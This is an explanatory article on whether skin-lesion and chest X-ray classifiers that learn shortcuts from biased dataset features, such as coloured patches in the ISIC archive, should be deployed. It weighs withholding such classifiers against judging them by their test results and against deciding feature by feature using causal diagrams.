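# Should medical classifiers that rely on biased dataset features be deployed?

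## What a medical classifier learns from a biased dataset

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a picture of part of a patient, such as a chest X-ray or a close-up of a mole, and assigns it to a class, such as melanoma or benign mole. Most recent classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those operations, called weights, by fitting them to thousands of images with known diagnoses. The network learns whatever patterns link the images to their diagnoses. Some of those patterns come from disease, and others come from how people collected the pictures. If a hospital photographs suspicious moles with one camera and ordinary moles with another, a network can get the right answers by detecting which camera took the picture.

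Researchers and clinicians disagree about whether anyone should use such a classifier on patients. Part of their disagreement goes back to how training works.

### Training on labelled images

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) trained a common type of skin cancer classifier. They took 21,804 images labeled benign or malignant from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) and set aside a random fifth for testing. They started with VGG16, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs. Its early layers convert the pixels into a list of numbers that describe the image. Nauta and colleagues left these layers unchanged and trained only the final ones, which convert the list into probabilities for benign and malignant that add up to one.

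Training needs a measure of error, which engineers call the loss. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, whose training settings Nauta and colleagues copied, use the usual one:

$$L = -\sum_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label of image $i$. If the network assigns a benign mole a 0.7 probability of being benign, that image adds 0.36 to the loss; at 0.99, it adds only 0.01. The computer passes some images through the network, calculates which direction to move each adjustable weight to reduce the loss, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats. Nauta and colleagues went through their training images ten times.

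The images enter the formula only through the probabilities of the correct labels, so any visible property that correlates with the label can lower the loss, whether it is the ragged border of a tumour or a ruler at the edge of the frame. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, use this standard procedure as the baseline for comparing remedies because it contains no term that discourages misleading cues. Dermatologists check for melanoma with the ABCD rule, which scores asymmetry, border, colour and the fine structures visible under magnification. A developer who trains a network on labels alone cannot restrict it to these features. As Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, the network selects features automatically and the researcher has no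 control over the selection.

### The coloured patches in the ISIC archive

Most AI projects on skin images use pictures from the ISIC archive, according to the review *Generative Adversarial Networks in Dermatology*. The archive pools pictures from many clinics and research groups and keeps growing. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) counts 81,155 images that include the patient's age and sex. All of them are dermoscopic, meaning they were taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier for examining skin.

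One contributor was the Study of Nevi in Children (SONIC). Nevi are moles, and having many of them is a strong sign of melanoma risk. Moles change a lot in childhood and adolescence, so those years are a good time to study how they form. *The study of nevi in children* (2016) explains that doctors who know what normal change looks like can better recognise abnormal change. The project did not need cancer cases. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) describes how SONIC's investigators placed large, brightly coloured patches on the skin next to the healthy moles. The machine-learning literature is inconsistent about what the patches are. Rieger and colleagues call them band-aids, while Nauta and colleagues call them colour calibration charts.

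The patches became a problem only when SONIC's images of children's moles were added to an archive whose melanomas came from elsewhere. In the copy that Nauta and colleagues downloaded, 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) showed a patch, and none of the 2,506 malignant images did. Labeling every lesion with a patch benign and every other lesion malignant, without using any information about the mole, would correctly classify all of the cancers and 46% of the benign lesions in that copy. The absence of a patch is also informative, since about 20% of the images without one are malignant, compared with 11% of the whole collection.

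During training, a weight change that raises the predicted probability of "benign" for images with a patch lowers the loss on thousands of images. It doesn't raise the loss on any malignant image, because none of them has a patch. Nauta and colleagues drew their test images at random from the same archive, so the patch is an equally good cue there, and a high test score doesn't show whether the classifier relies on it.

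A patch of this kind is a biased feature, meaning a property whose link with the diagnosis in the dataset comes wholly or partly from how people collected the data. It becomes a shortcut if the classifier uses it instead of, or alongside, signs of the disease. Many awkward cases fall under "partly". Dermatologists rightly consider a patient's age when they examine a mole. But an archive that includes thousands of healthy children's moles probably makes youth look more reassuring than it is in a clinic, so age is a biased feature with real medical content. Other candidates have no medical content. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues, 2019) lists dark corners, marker ink, gel bubbles and ruler marks among the traces that photography leaves on skin images.

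### Measuring how often a classifier is right

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a mole examined, and 20 of the moles are cancerous. A classifier flags some of the 1,000 moles for a biopsy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No cancer | 196 | 784 | 980 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the classifier flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, here 784 of 980, or 80%. Even with these rates, the classifier misses two cancers and flags 196 healthy patients, so only about one in twelve flagged patients has cancer.

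That last proportion depends heavily on how common the disease is. Of the ISIC images that *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* retrieved with a benign or malignant label, 12% were malignant. If 120 of 1,000 patients had cancer, a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity would find 108 of the cancers and raise 176 false alarms, so more than one in three flagged patients would have the disease. Bissoto and colleagues warn that the class frequencies in research datasets match no real population, partly because researchers need enough melanomas to train on. The proportion calculated from an archive is therefore a poor guide to the proportion in a clinic.

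The classifier produces a score, and a person must choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The crude patch rule, which ignores the mole itself, shows how much a biased feature can raise the AUC. A random benign lesion from Nauta and colleagues' download has a patch with probability 0.465, in which case the cancer scores higher; otherwise the two tie. The rule's AUC is therefore 0.465 + 0.5 × 0.535, or 0.73.

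An AUC also doesn't directly measure how well a classifier works on patients who differ from those in the test. A distribution shift is a difference in patients, equipment or practices between the training data and the places where doctors use the classifier. Müller and Berens illustrate an extreme case, in which a cue that accompanies the disease in the training data accompanies its absence in the test data. This kind of reversal would happen with the patches if nurses at a clinic marked the most worrying moles with bright stickers. The standard precaution is external validation, which means testing on data from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Bissoto and colleagues did something close to this when they trained networks on 2,594 ISIC images and tested them on 872 images from a separate teaching collection, the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. Performance fell, as they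 had expected given the differences between the collections.

### Four claims about a biased feature

The claim that the patches bias a classifier can mean any of four things: that patches predict the diagnosis in the dataset, that an analyst can tell from the network's internal values whether a patch is present, that a patch changes the classifier's output, or that patches cause wrong diagnoses in patients. Writers often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own evidence.

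Counting is enough to show that a feature predicts the diagnosis in a dataset, and some experiments with networks show little more than that. Bissoto and colleagues covered the lesions with black boxes, large enough to hide even their size, and trained networks on what remained. The networks reached a higher AUC than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists scored on a benchmark of 100 intact images. The comparison is rough because the dermatologists judged different images, but the networks clearly found something predictive outside the lesion. However, Bissoto and colleagues blacked out the training images as well as the test images. A network trained on whole images can also use the lesion, so it may depend much less on the surroundings.

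A different test checks whether a feature can be recovered from the network's internal values, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. The analyst collects these values and checks whether they separate images with the feature from images without it, for example by training a small second classifier on them. Müller and Berens studied networks that detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as a potential shortcut. They examined how much information about sex remained in the values used for the diagnosis and found differences between training methods that the classification scores had not revealed.

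Those values can contain information that doesn't affect the score. If a final layer computed its score as 2*a* + 0*b*, where *a* measures how ragged the mole's border is and *b* is 1 if there is a patch, an analyst could read the patch off *b* without error, but the patch would not change the score. The early layers of Nauta and colleagues' network, for example, were trained on everyday photographs and then kept fixed, so they would very likely register a bright coloured oval even if ovals were unrelated to the diagnoses.

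A classifier relies on a feature if changing only that feature would change its output. Nauta and colleagues tested this by pasting patches into images of cancers and painting over the patches in benign images, and they found that their classifier relied on the patches. Reimers and colleagues reached the same conclusion about other skin classifiers using a statistical criterion. They counted a classifier as relying on a feature if its output still varied with the feature among images with the same true diagnosis. Reliance comes in degrees. If a patch lowers the malignant probability of a melanoma from 0.95 to 0.80 and the threshold is 0.5, the classifier relies on the patch but still flags the melanoma.

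A patch causes a missed cancer only if it appears in a photograph of a real patient's melanoma and pushes the score below the threshold. Nauta and colleagues describe how this could happen when a doctor photographs a lesion next to a patch before anyone knows the diagnosis. It cannot happen in a clinic that owns no patches. The milder risk there is that the network scores lesions slightly higher because they lack a patch, which would raise extra false alarms.

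Rieger and colleagues trained an ordinary network that had an AUC of 0.93 on all test images and 0.87 on those without patches. They also trained a network of the same design on data that excluded every patched image, and its AUCs were 0.93 and 0.88. The second network had no chance to learn the shortcut, so most of the gap must have another source, and attributing all of it to the shortcut would overstate the shortcut's effect. Perhaps children's moles are easy to tell from melanomas. These results don't establish whether the shortcut is harmful, though, because the test set had no cancers with a patch alongside, where relying on the shortcut would do the most damage.

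### Classifiers in clinical use

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public list of AI-enabled medical devices authorised for sale had 1,614 entries in its 4 September 2026 update, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA authorised fewer than two of these devices a year on average between 1995 and 2014, but 331 in 2025, according to a count by Golshani and Joseph summarised in GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026).

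These totals are only a loose guide to how many patients classifiers have helped to diagnose. They count devices authorised for sale, some of which may not be used, and some of which have purposes other than diagnosis. The list also omits some products, because the FDA compiles it mainly by searching for AI-related terms in the summary documents of authorised devices.

How cleared devices affect patients is largely unknown. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and the medical literature for all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. He could link 34 of them to a registered prospective trial, and only three had evaluations that covered outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Lunde adds that FDA clearance often opens the way to sales worldwide, including in poorer countries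 where nobody has checked the product on local patients. A distribution shift could go unnoticed under these conditions.

Most devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) describes it as a streamlined process for products similar to existing ones. In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt radiology AI from even this review. Its reasons included uneven performance between devices and the risk of false results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

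Diagnostic classifiers are safety-critical because a false result can injure or kill a patient. Melanoma can be lethal, but it offers a chance of early detection and cure that Scope, in *Principles for Melanoma Diagnosis Learned From the Study of Nevi in Children*, considers unique among cancers. A patient whom a classifier wrongly clears may lose that chance. A false alarm does much less harm, usually a needless biopsy and some weeks of worry, but false alarms affect many more people. Errors that come from a shortcut also repeat, because every copy of a classifier will tend to misclassify the same kind of image in every hospital that has installed it, whereas two dermatologists will tend to misdiagnose different patients.

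Researchers and clinicians disagree about whether to deploy a classifier that relies on a biased feature. Some say hospitals should not use it on patients until its developers have removed that reliance. Others say the decision should depend on how well it performs in tests on patients like those it will serve, whatever features it uses. A third group would decide feature by feature, according to whether the link between the feature and the disease is likely to hold where doctors will use the classifier.

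## Two opposed views: withhold the classifier, or judge it by its test results

The argument for withholding a classifier that relies on a biased feature has four premises:

1. The classifier must be right about patients who differ from those in its training data.
2. The link between a biased feature and the disease can break without warning.
3. Test images from the same source as the training images share the bias, so a test on them hides it.
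4. A dataset in which researchers have found one biased feature probably contains others that they have not found.

If all of this is true, nobody knows how often the classifier will be wrong about its future patients. Supporters of withholding it conclude that hospitals should not use it until its developers have removed its reliance on biased features. People who would judge the classifier by its test results accept much of this argument, but they don't think it justifies a ban.

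### Replies to the four premises

Few people dispute that hospitals will use a classifier on unfamiliar patients. The usual reply is that a hospital can limit how unfamiliar they are by using the classifier only with the kinds of patient and camera it was tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for named conditions. But hospitals buy new cameras and hire new photographers, so this protects patients only if someone notices when a change takes the classifier outside its tested range.

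In *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data*, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) give an example of a correlation that can fail when a classifier is used on new patients. Growth is a warning sign in a mole, so dermatologists sometimes draw a scale on the skin beside a lesion they suspect is malignant. A network trained on their photographs can learn to associate the scale with cancer. But a mole that a dermatologist hasn't yet examined won't have a scale beside it.

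Suppose dermatologists drew a scale beside 60% of the melanomas in an archive, and the classifier flags 95% of melanomas with a scale and 70% of those without. Its sensitivity on the archive is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70, or 85%. In a clinic where nobody draws scales, its sensitivity is 70%, so it misses six melanomas in twenty instead of three. Nothing in its output would alert the clinic to this drop.

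Supporters of testing answer that hospitals can audit a classifier after installing it, but an audit works poorly for this failure. A clinic normally biopsies the moles that the classifier flags, so it learns about false alarms within weeks. It doesn't biopsy the moles that the classifier clears, so it may learn about a missed melanoma only when the patient comes back with a larger one. The clinic could count how many of its photographs contain a scale, but only if someone has told it that scales affect the classifier's results.

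A better reply is that links between ordinary medical facts and disease can break too. In one case, researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than average. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. If a hospital used these predictions to decide who could go home, it would take away the care that had made them accurate. A rule against only biased features would not have caught this problem, because asthma is a real medical condition and not a result of how the data was collected.

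Both sides agree that testing on images from the same archive can hide a shortcut, but they disagree about tests on images from elsewhere. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) concluded that networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays owed most of their performance to shortcuts. They warn that even external validation may not be enough, because some shortcuts work in many hospitals. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken in different hospitals, and sex will be a useful cue wherever men make up more of the confirmed cases.

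A shortcut may do harm even if it holds at every hospital, because it may tell doctors nothing new. They already know a fact such as the patient's sex, and they may count it twice, once in their own judgement and once through the score. Doctors could also leave a fact out because they wrongly assume that the score includes it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a similar risk in American courts, which use a score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin thinks that many of them may not know it is missing. If nobody can follow how a network produces its score, a doctor can't tell which facts about the patient the score already reflects.

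The premise about undiscovered features has good support. Reimers and colleagues, who tested skin classifiers for reliance on patches, warn that datasets may contain many unknown biases. Other networks diagnosed moles from photographs with the lesion blacked out, and nobody has a complete list of the features they used.

This premise is too broad, because it counts equally against a classifier that nobody has checked for shortcuts. A classifier with a known shortcut even has one advantage, since its developers can design tests around the shortcut. Anyone who relies on this premise should want to withhold every opaque classifier, whatever researchers have found in it. Some supporters of withholding do want that, at least for serious decisions, but their position then doesn't depend on the discovery of a biased feature.

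### What supporters of withholding have written

Reimers and colleagues call it worrying that nearly all the skin classifiers they tested used the coloured patches, and they write that "more work is needed before we can employ automatic classifiers for diagnoses". They suggest retraining as a possible solution, so they are asking for a delay rather than a permanent ban. They also hold that classifiers should not base predictions on patches or on a patient's age, sex or skin colour, although dermatologists themselves take age into account.

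*Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, the published version of the paper with the drawn scales, reports that many people and domain experts advise against deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) in safety-critical and security-critical uses, even where it outperforms human experts. Its examples of such uses are detecting skin cancer and predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. The paper gives bias as one reason for the experts' concern.

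This report of expert advice is weak evidence. Its only reference is a study comparing human readers with algorithms on skin lesions, which supports the claim that the algorithms did better but doesn't identify the experts who advise against using them. We can't tell from the passage how many experts hold this view, whether they are doctors or computer scientists, or whether they would change their minds about a classifier without the bias.

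DeGrave and colleagues conclude, more specifically, that developers should treat explainable AI as a prerequisite for using such systems in clinics. Explainable AI methods try to show what led a classifier to its output. The most common is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the result most. DeGrave and colleagues want these methods to be used to confirm that a classifier responds to signs of disease. Kundu (2021), a piece from the Johns Hopkins Hospital, states a similar requirement in its title, *AI in medicine must be explainable*.

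Others have drawn different advice from the COVID-19 paper. HealthExec, a trade publication, opened its report by saying that black-box AI (systems whose workings people cannot follow) "should be barred" from reading medical images in clinics. The word "barred" is HealthExec's, and DeGrave and colleagues themselves call for continued caution. Lee, the senior researcher, told her university's news service that she expects there will eventually be reliable ways to prevent shortcuts. A US government patient-safety site summarized the published article and listed better training data and external validation among the needs the study revealed.

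### Interpretable models as an alternative

Rudin also wants to keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions, but she doubts that explanations can make them safe. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. A perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misrepresents it in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

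Even perfect agreement on outputs would not show that the two models use the same features. Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple model to the scores and found that race helped to predict them. Race correlates with age and criminal history, so the simple model could use race to predict the scores even if COMPAS did not use it. Saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's illustrations, the map of the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky is almost the same as the map for a flute.

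Her alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough that people can follow it, see which features it uses and argue about them. She argues that such a model need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results made it possible to find and correct errors in the data, which improved performance more than changing the algorithm did.

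Most of this evidence comes from tables of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of past arrests, whereas the individual pixels in a photograph mean nothing on their own. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has greatly improved accuracy on images and that interpretability is much harder to define for them, but she thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

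For skin lesions there is an obvious way to try. A developer can measure the properties that dermatologists look for and give the classifier only those measurements. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, built a classifier of this kind and trained a neural network on the same collection, 1,179 lesions that people in Brazil had photographed with smartphones. Using programs that students had originally written for an image-analysis course, they measured ten properties, including asymmetry, the irregularity of the border and the number of bluish-white pixels. These hand-crafted features went into a logistic regression:

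$$P(\text{cancer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_{10} x_{10})}}$$

Each $x$ is a measurement, and the matching $\theta$ is its weight. If the weight on asymmetry is positive, asymmetrical lesions score higher, and anyone can see from the weight how much higher. If one of the ten measurements were the presence of a patch, a reviewer could see its weight and delete that measurement.

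Pedersen and colleagues varied the share of women in the training data from none to all, and tested each classifier separately on women and men. Changing the share made no significant difference to either classifier. These are the average AUCs:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on hand-crafted features | 0.745 | 0.727 |
| Neural network | 0.716 | 0.758 |

The classifiers' average performance across the two sexes was almost identical (0.736 and 0.737). The network did significantly better on men than on women, while the logistic regression showed no significant difference. Pedersen and colleagues therefore describe the logistic regression as more robust.

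The result is only weak evidence for Rudin's position. Pedersen and colleagues state that they did not aim to compare the two methods. Because they had limited computing power, they tested the network on only two groups of 104 patients, compared with five groups for the logistic regression, so the network's advantage on men may partly reflect who was in those two groups. They also had a small training set and didn't tune the network's settings, and neither classifier came close to the best published results. Reimers and colleagues note that skin classifiers built on hand-crafted features have generally performed worse than deep networks.

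The experiment also concerned patients' sex and didn't test whether ink, rulers or patches affected either classifier. Hand-crafted features should help with those, because most of the ten measurements describe only the lesion. However, one compares the lesion's redness with that of the surrounding skin, so a coloured patch there might still alter that measurement.

A simple formula alone does not prevent shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues also tried a logistic regression, and it lost as much performance at new hospitals as their full network did. Its inputs were 1,024 numbers that a network trained on everyday photographs had computed from each X-ray. Nobody chose those numbers for their medical meaning, so they could reflect the markings on an X-ray as easily as the lungs. In a classifier like Pedersen and colleagues', the protection comes from people choosing the inputs.

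### The case for test results

In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher London argues that health professionals routinely overestimate their ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue the statistical methods that often outperform them. He also points out that doctors have never needed an explanation for every treatment that works. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. On this view, when knowledge of causes is incomplete, carefully measured results should count for more than a convincing explanation of them.

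Treatments with convincing explanations have also hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. They developed more cancer than the comparison group and died at a higher rate, and the investigators stopped the trial early. Similarly, a developer who shows that a network attends to the border of a mole has given a plausible reason to trust it, but someone still has to count its errors to find out whether it works.

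*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives this view a philosophical basis called computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in trusting a result if the process behind it reliably gives correct results, even if nobody can follow the steps. Evidence of reliability can come from validation, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Most people trust a thermometer on similar grounds. But a process is reliable only under certain conditions. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can detect melanoma reliably in the ISIC archive and unreliably in a clinic, so a long record of success on the archive doesn't show that it will work in the clinic.

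Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, caution against requiring classifiers in clinical use to be explainable. They review current explanation methods and describe how these can fail when doctors use them to make decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher whose team tested saliency maps, reached a similar view of that method. In ScienceBlog's report, he calls the maps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

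Some philosophers reply that accuracy is the wrong thing to maximise, because the doctor makes the final decision and may decide better with a slightly less accurate classifier that she understands. This is an empirical claim, and some evidence counts against it. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi cites an experiment in which people caught fewer of a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula.

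In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care doctors and people without clinical training diagnosed skin lesions from images, sometimes with only an AI prediction and sometimes with an explanation as well (Digital Health Insights, 2026). Explanations did more harm than good in some situations. In HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, apparently about the same research, co-author Roxana Daneshjou says that wrong outputs with explanations were most likely to mislead the people with the least medical knowledge.

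These findings weaken DeGrave and colleagues' case less than they seem to. Ghassemi and colleagues are mainly concerned with doctors reading explanations while deciding about individual patients. DeGrave and colleagues used explanations to look for shortcuts before any patient was involved, then checked what they found by altering the X-rays and watching the score change. An explanation method can be too unreliable for a doctor but still useful to a developer, who has time to test each suggestion. Both groups could accept a rule that developers must search for shortcuts before release and that hospitals need not show explanations to doctors. They would still disagree about whether a classifier that had passed demanding external tests could be used without such a search.

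### Whether a shortcut resembles a drug with an unknown mechanism

The central argument for judging classifiers by their test results compares them to drugs. This comparison is weaker for classifiers that rely on shortcuts than for opaque classifiers in general. Nobody knew how aspirin relieved pain, but it worked through the chemistry of the human body, which is much the same everywhere, so a result in one country was good evidence about patients in another. The link between coloured patches and healthy moles came from the habits of one research project. No biological process maintains that link, and other clinics have no reason to follow the same habits.

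The two cases also differ in what people know. In London's examples, doctors had good evidence that a treatment such as lithium worked but didn't know why. Once researchers have shown that a classifier relies on patches, they can explain part of its success, and that part has nothing to do with melanoma. A closer parallel would be a drug that doctors had given mostly to their healthier patients, who would live longer than the others even if the drug did nothing. A doctor who discovered this would stop treating their survival as evidence for the drug, even though many good drugs have unknown mechanisms.

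Defenders of testing have two good answers. First, a treatment has to cause recovery, but a diagnostic sign only has to accompany the disease reliably, so a cue with no causal role can still be useful. Second, the effects of drugs vary too. Patients in ordinary clinics are often older or have more illnesses than trial volunteers, and doctors constantly make judgements that go beyond the trial evidence.

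The more careful defenders also attach conditions. They want developers to test a classifier on several datasets that reflect the variety of real clinics, and to look for circumstances in which its accuracy collapses. Hospitals would then use it only for the exact task it had passed, and would keep checking it. The pneumonia network shows why the exact task matters. It correctly predicted that asthmatic patients died less often under the usual care, and a hospital could have used it to find other patients who needed more care than they were getting, but it was the wrong tool for deciding whom to send home.

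Under these conditions, judging classifiers by their test results is still defensible, but much more demanding. Photographic habits vary between hospitals more than human biology does, so a classifier that may rely on shortcuts needs testing in more places than a drug does, and again whenever a hospital changes its equipment. Very few of the devices on the American market have even one published evaluation of their effect on patients' health. Anyone serious about judging by test results would therefore also withhold many classifiers for now, until someone has tested them.

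### The cost of withholding

Withholding a classifier harms patients if it would have done better than the care they otherwise get. Reimers and colleagues want more work done before anyone uses these systems for diagnosis, but they also observe that most regions have too few medical staff to offer everyone regular skin checks.

At the clinic where the drawn scales are missing, the classifier's sensitivity has fallen to 70%, so it finds 14 of every 20 melanomas. If a dermatologist at the same clinic would find 17, patients are better off with the dermatologist. But if the nearest dermatologist is a day's journey away and most people never go, the classifier could save lives despite its shortcut, and a rule that forbids biased features everywhere would withhold it there too.

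But a shortage of specialists also weakens the case for the classifier. At a specificity of 80%, it flags one healthy person in five, and a region with hardly any dermatologists can't examine them all quickly. People it wrongly clears may ignore a growing mole they would otherwise have worried about. The region would also struggle to test the classifier on its own patients, because specialists have to establish the true diagnoses first. *Artificial intelligence and the future of global health* describes hopes that AI will help low-income and middle-income countries, but reports that much of the research leaves out the ethical, regulatory and practical issues that widespread use would raise.

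The harm from withholding a classifier also depends on how long the delay lasts. Patients lose little by waiting if developers can remove the shortcut in a month. But if nobody knows how to remove it, the delay may never end, and supporters of withholding need to show that the shortcut is more dangerous than years without the classifier.

### Four questions of fact

People who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about how much risk a patient should bear, but much of this dispute depends on four questions that experiments can help answer.

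One question is whether developers can detect which biased features, or shortcuts, a classifier uses. If their methods are dependable, requiring a search for shortcuts before release is reasonable, and undiscovered ones are less of a concern. If the methods miss many shortcuts, a classifier with no known shortcut deserves little more trust than one with a known shortcut.

The decision also depends on how much worse the classifier performs when the feature it relies on no longer predicts the disease. A drop in sensitivity from 85% to 83% would rarely justify withholding a useful classifier, but a drop to 50% among the patients most likely to have cancer would be hard to excuse.

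If developers can completely remove a classifier's reliance on biased features without losing much accuracy, there is little reason to release the biased version. If retraining only hides the reliance or makes the classifier worse for everyone, developers must choose between releasing the biased classifier and releasing none.

Judging a classifier by its test results assumes that tests before release can predict its errors in hospitals that supplied no data. Whether they can depends on which patients and settings the tests include, and on whether a classifier that relies on a shortcut can pass them all and still fail in a new clinic.

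## A third view: decide feature by feature

A patient's age and a coloured patch beside a mole can both help a classifier score well on an archive. Age predicts many diseases because bodies change as they get older, and this happens in every hospital. The patch predicts a healthy mole because one research project stuck patches next to healthy moles. People who would decide feature by feature ask why a feature predicts the disease and whether that reason will still hold where doctors use the classifier. They might accept reliance on age but not on patches, even if both improved the test results equally.

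To apply this view, a developer has to know how each link between a feature and the disease arose. A group centred on Imperial College London has proposed a way to write this down.

### Drawing the causes

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) ask developers to reconstruct the full story of a dataset and draw it as a causal diagram. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value would change the chances of B if everything else stayed the same. In one of their examples, sunlight damages skin cells and the damage can lead to cancer, so arrows run from sunlight to damage and from damage to cancer. Another arrow runs from sunlight to vitamin D. Vitamin D levels therefore predict skin damage, but neither causes the other, so taking vitamin D pills would not repair the damage.

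Vitamin D pills can also make a useful feature less reliable. A high vitamin D level is a reasonable sign of sun exposure where people get most of their vitamin D from the sun, so a classifier could use it there, but it is a much weaker sign where many people take supplements. Vitamin D does not cause the skin damage in either place, so asking whether a feature causes the disease is not quite enough. Even a melanoma's ragged border, which is a useful sign, is an effect of the cancer. A feature's reliability depends on whether the processes that connect it to the disease will be the same in the new clinic.

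The diagram also depends on how the moles were diagnosed. If a laboratory diagnosed each mole from a biopsy, the arrow runs from the disease to the image, because editing the photograph would not change the laboratory's result. If a dermatologist labelled the mole by looking at it, the arrow runs from the image to the label, and the network learns to imitate the dermatologist. Biopsies are better evidence, but doctors biopsy only moles that look suspicious. As Castro and colleagues point out, a dataset of biopsied moles therefore doesn't represent moles in general.

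They distinguish five ways in which a clinic can differ from the training data. Its patients may differ in age, sex or habits (population shift). The disease may be more or less common (prevalence shift), or may change the body differently (manifestation shift). Doctors may label the same image differently (annotation shift), and the scanner or its settings may differ (acquisition shift). A developer who knows how common the disease is in the new clinic can correct for prevalence shift with simple arithmetic, but correcting for manifestation shift requires strong assumptions about what changed.

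Real hospitals often differ in several of these ways at once. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, every model did worse when moved between institutions, and the investigators considered all five shifts relevant. In the test data from Duke University, 36 of 78 cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset called iCAD. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and more of them were Black.

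### Three ways to link a group with a diagnosis

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, use the same diagrams to study groups of patients, such as an age group or everyone from one region. They divide the contents of an image into signs that the disease causes, $X_Z$, and features that reveal the patient's group, $X_A$. A dataset is unbiased in their sense if, for someone who already knows the signs of disease, the group features add nothing about the label $Y$:

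$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y \mid X_Z)$$

This condition can fail in three main ways, which they call disparities. For each, they give an example of a link a classifier should use and one it should not.

| Disparity | A link to use | A link to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: the disease is more common in one group | Alzheimer's disease becomes more common with age | Racial groups have unequal access to dermatology clinics |
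| Presentation: the disease looks different in one group | Breast tissue differs in density between men and women | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound later than others |
| Annotation: people or software label one group differently | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software extracts diagnoses less accurately from reports in some languages |

In the dermatology example, the bias comes from who gets into the dataset. Suppose people from one racial group usually reach a clinic only when a lesion is already alarming. A larger share of their lesions in the data will be malignant, so a network will learn to assign them a higher baseline risk. At a clinic that everyone can reach easily, it will raise too many false alarms in that group.

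In the ultrasound example, the same disease looks mild in a region that refers patients early and advanced in one that refers them late. A network can learn to recognise each region's scanner and apply a different standard to images from that scanner. Jones and colleagues doubt that developers can generally fix this without collecting better data.

The osteoporosis example is less convincing. Jones and colleagues count age as a legitimate feature there only if the new hospital uses the same diagnostic criteria. But doctors considered age when they assigned the labels, so a classifier's agreement with those labels doesn't show that the doctors gave age the right weight.

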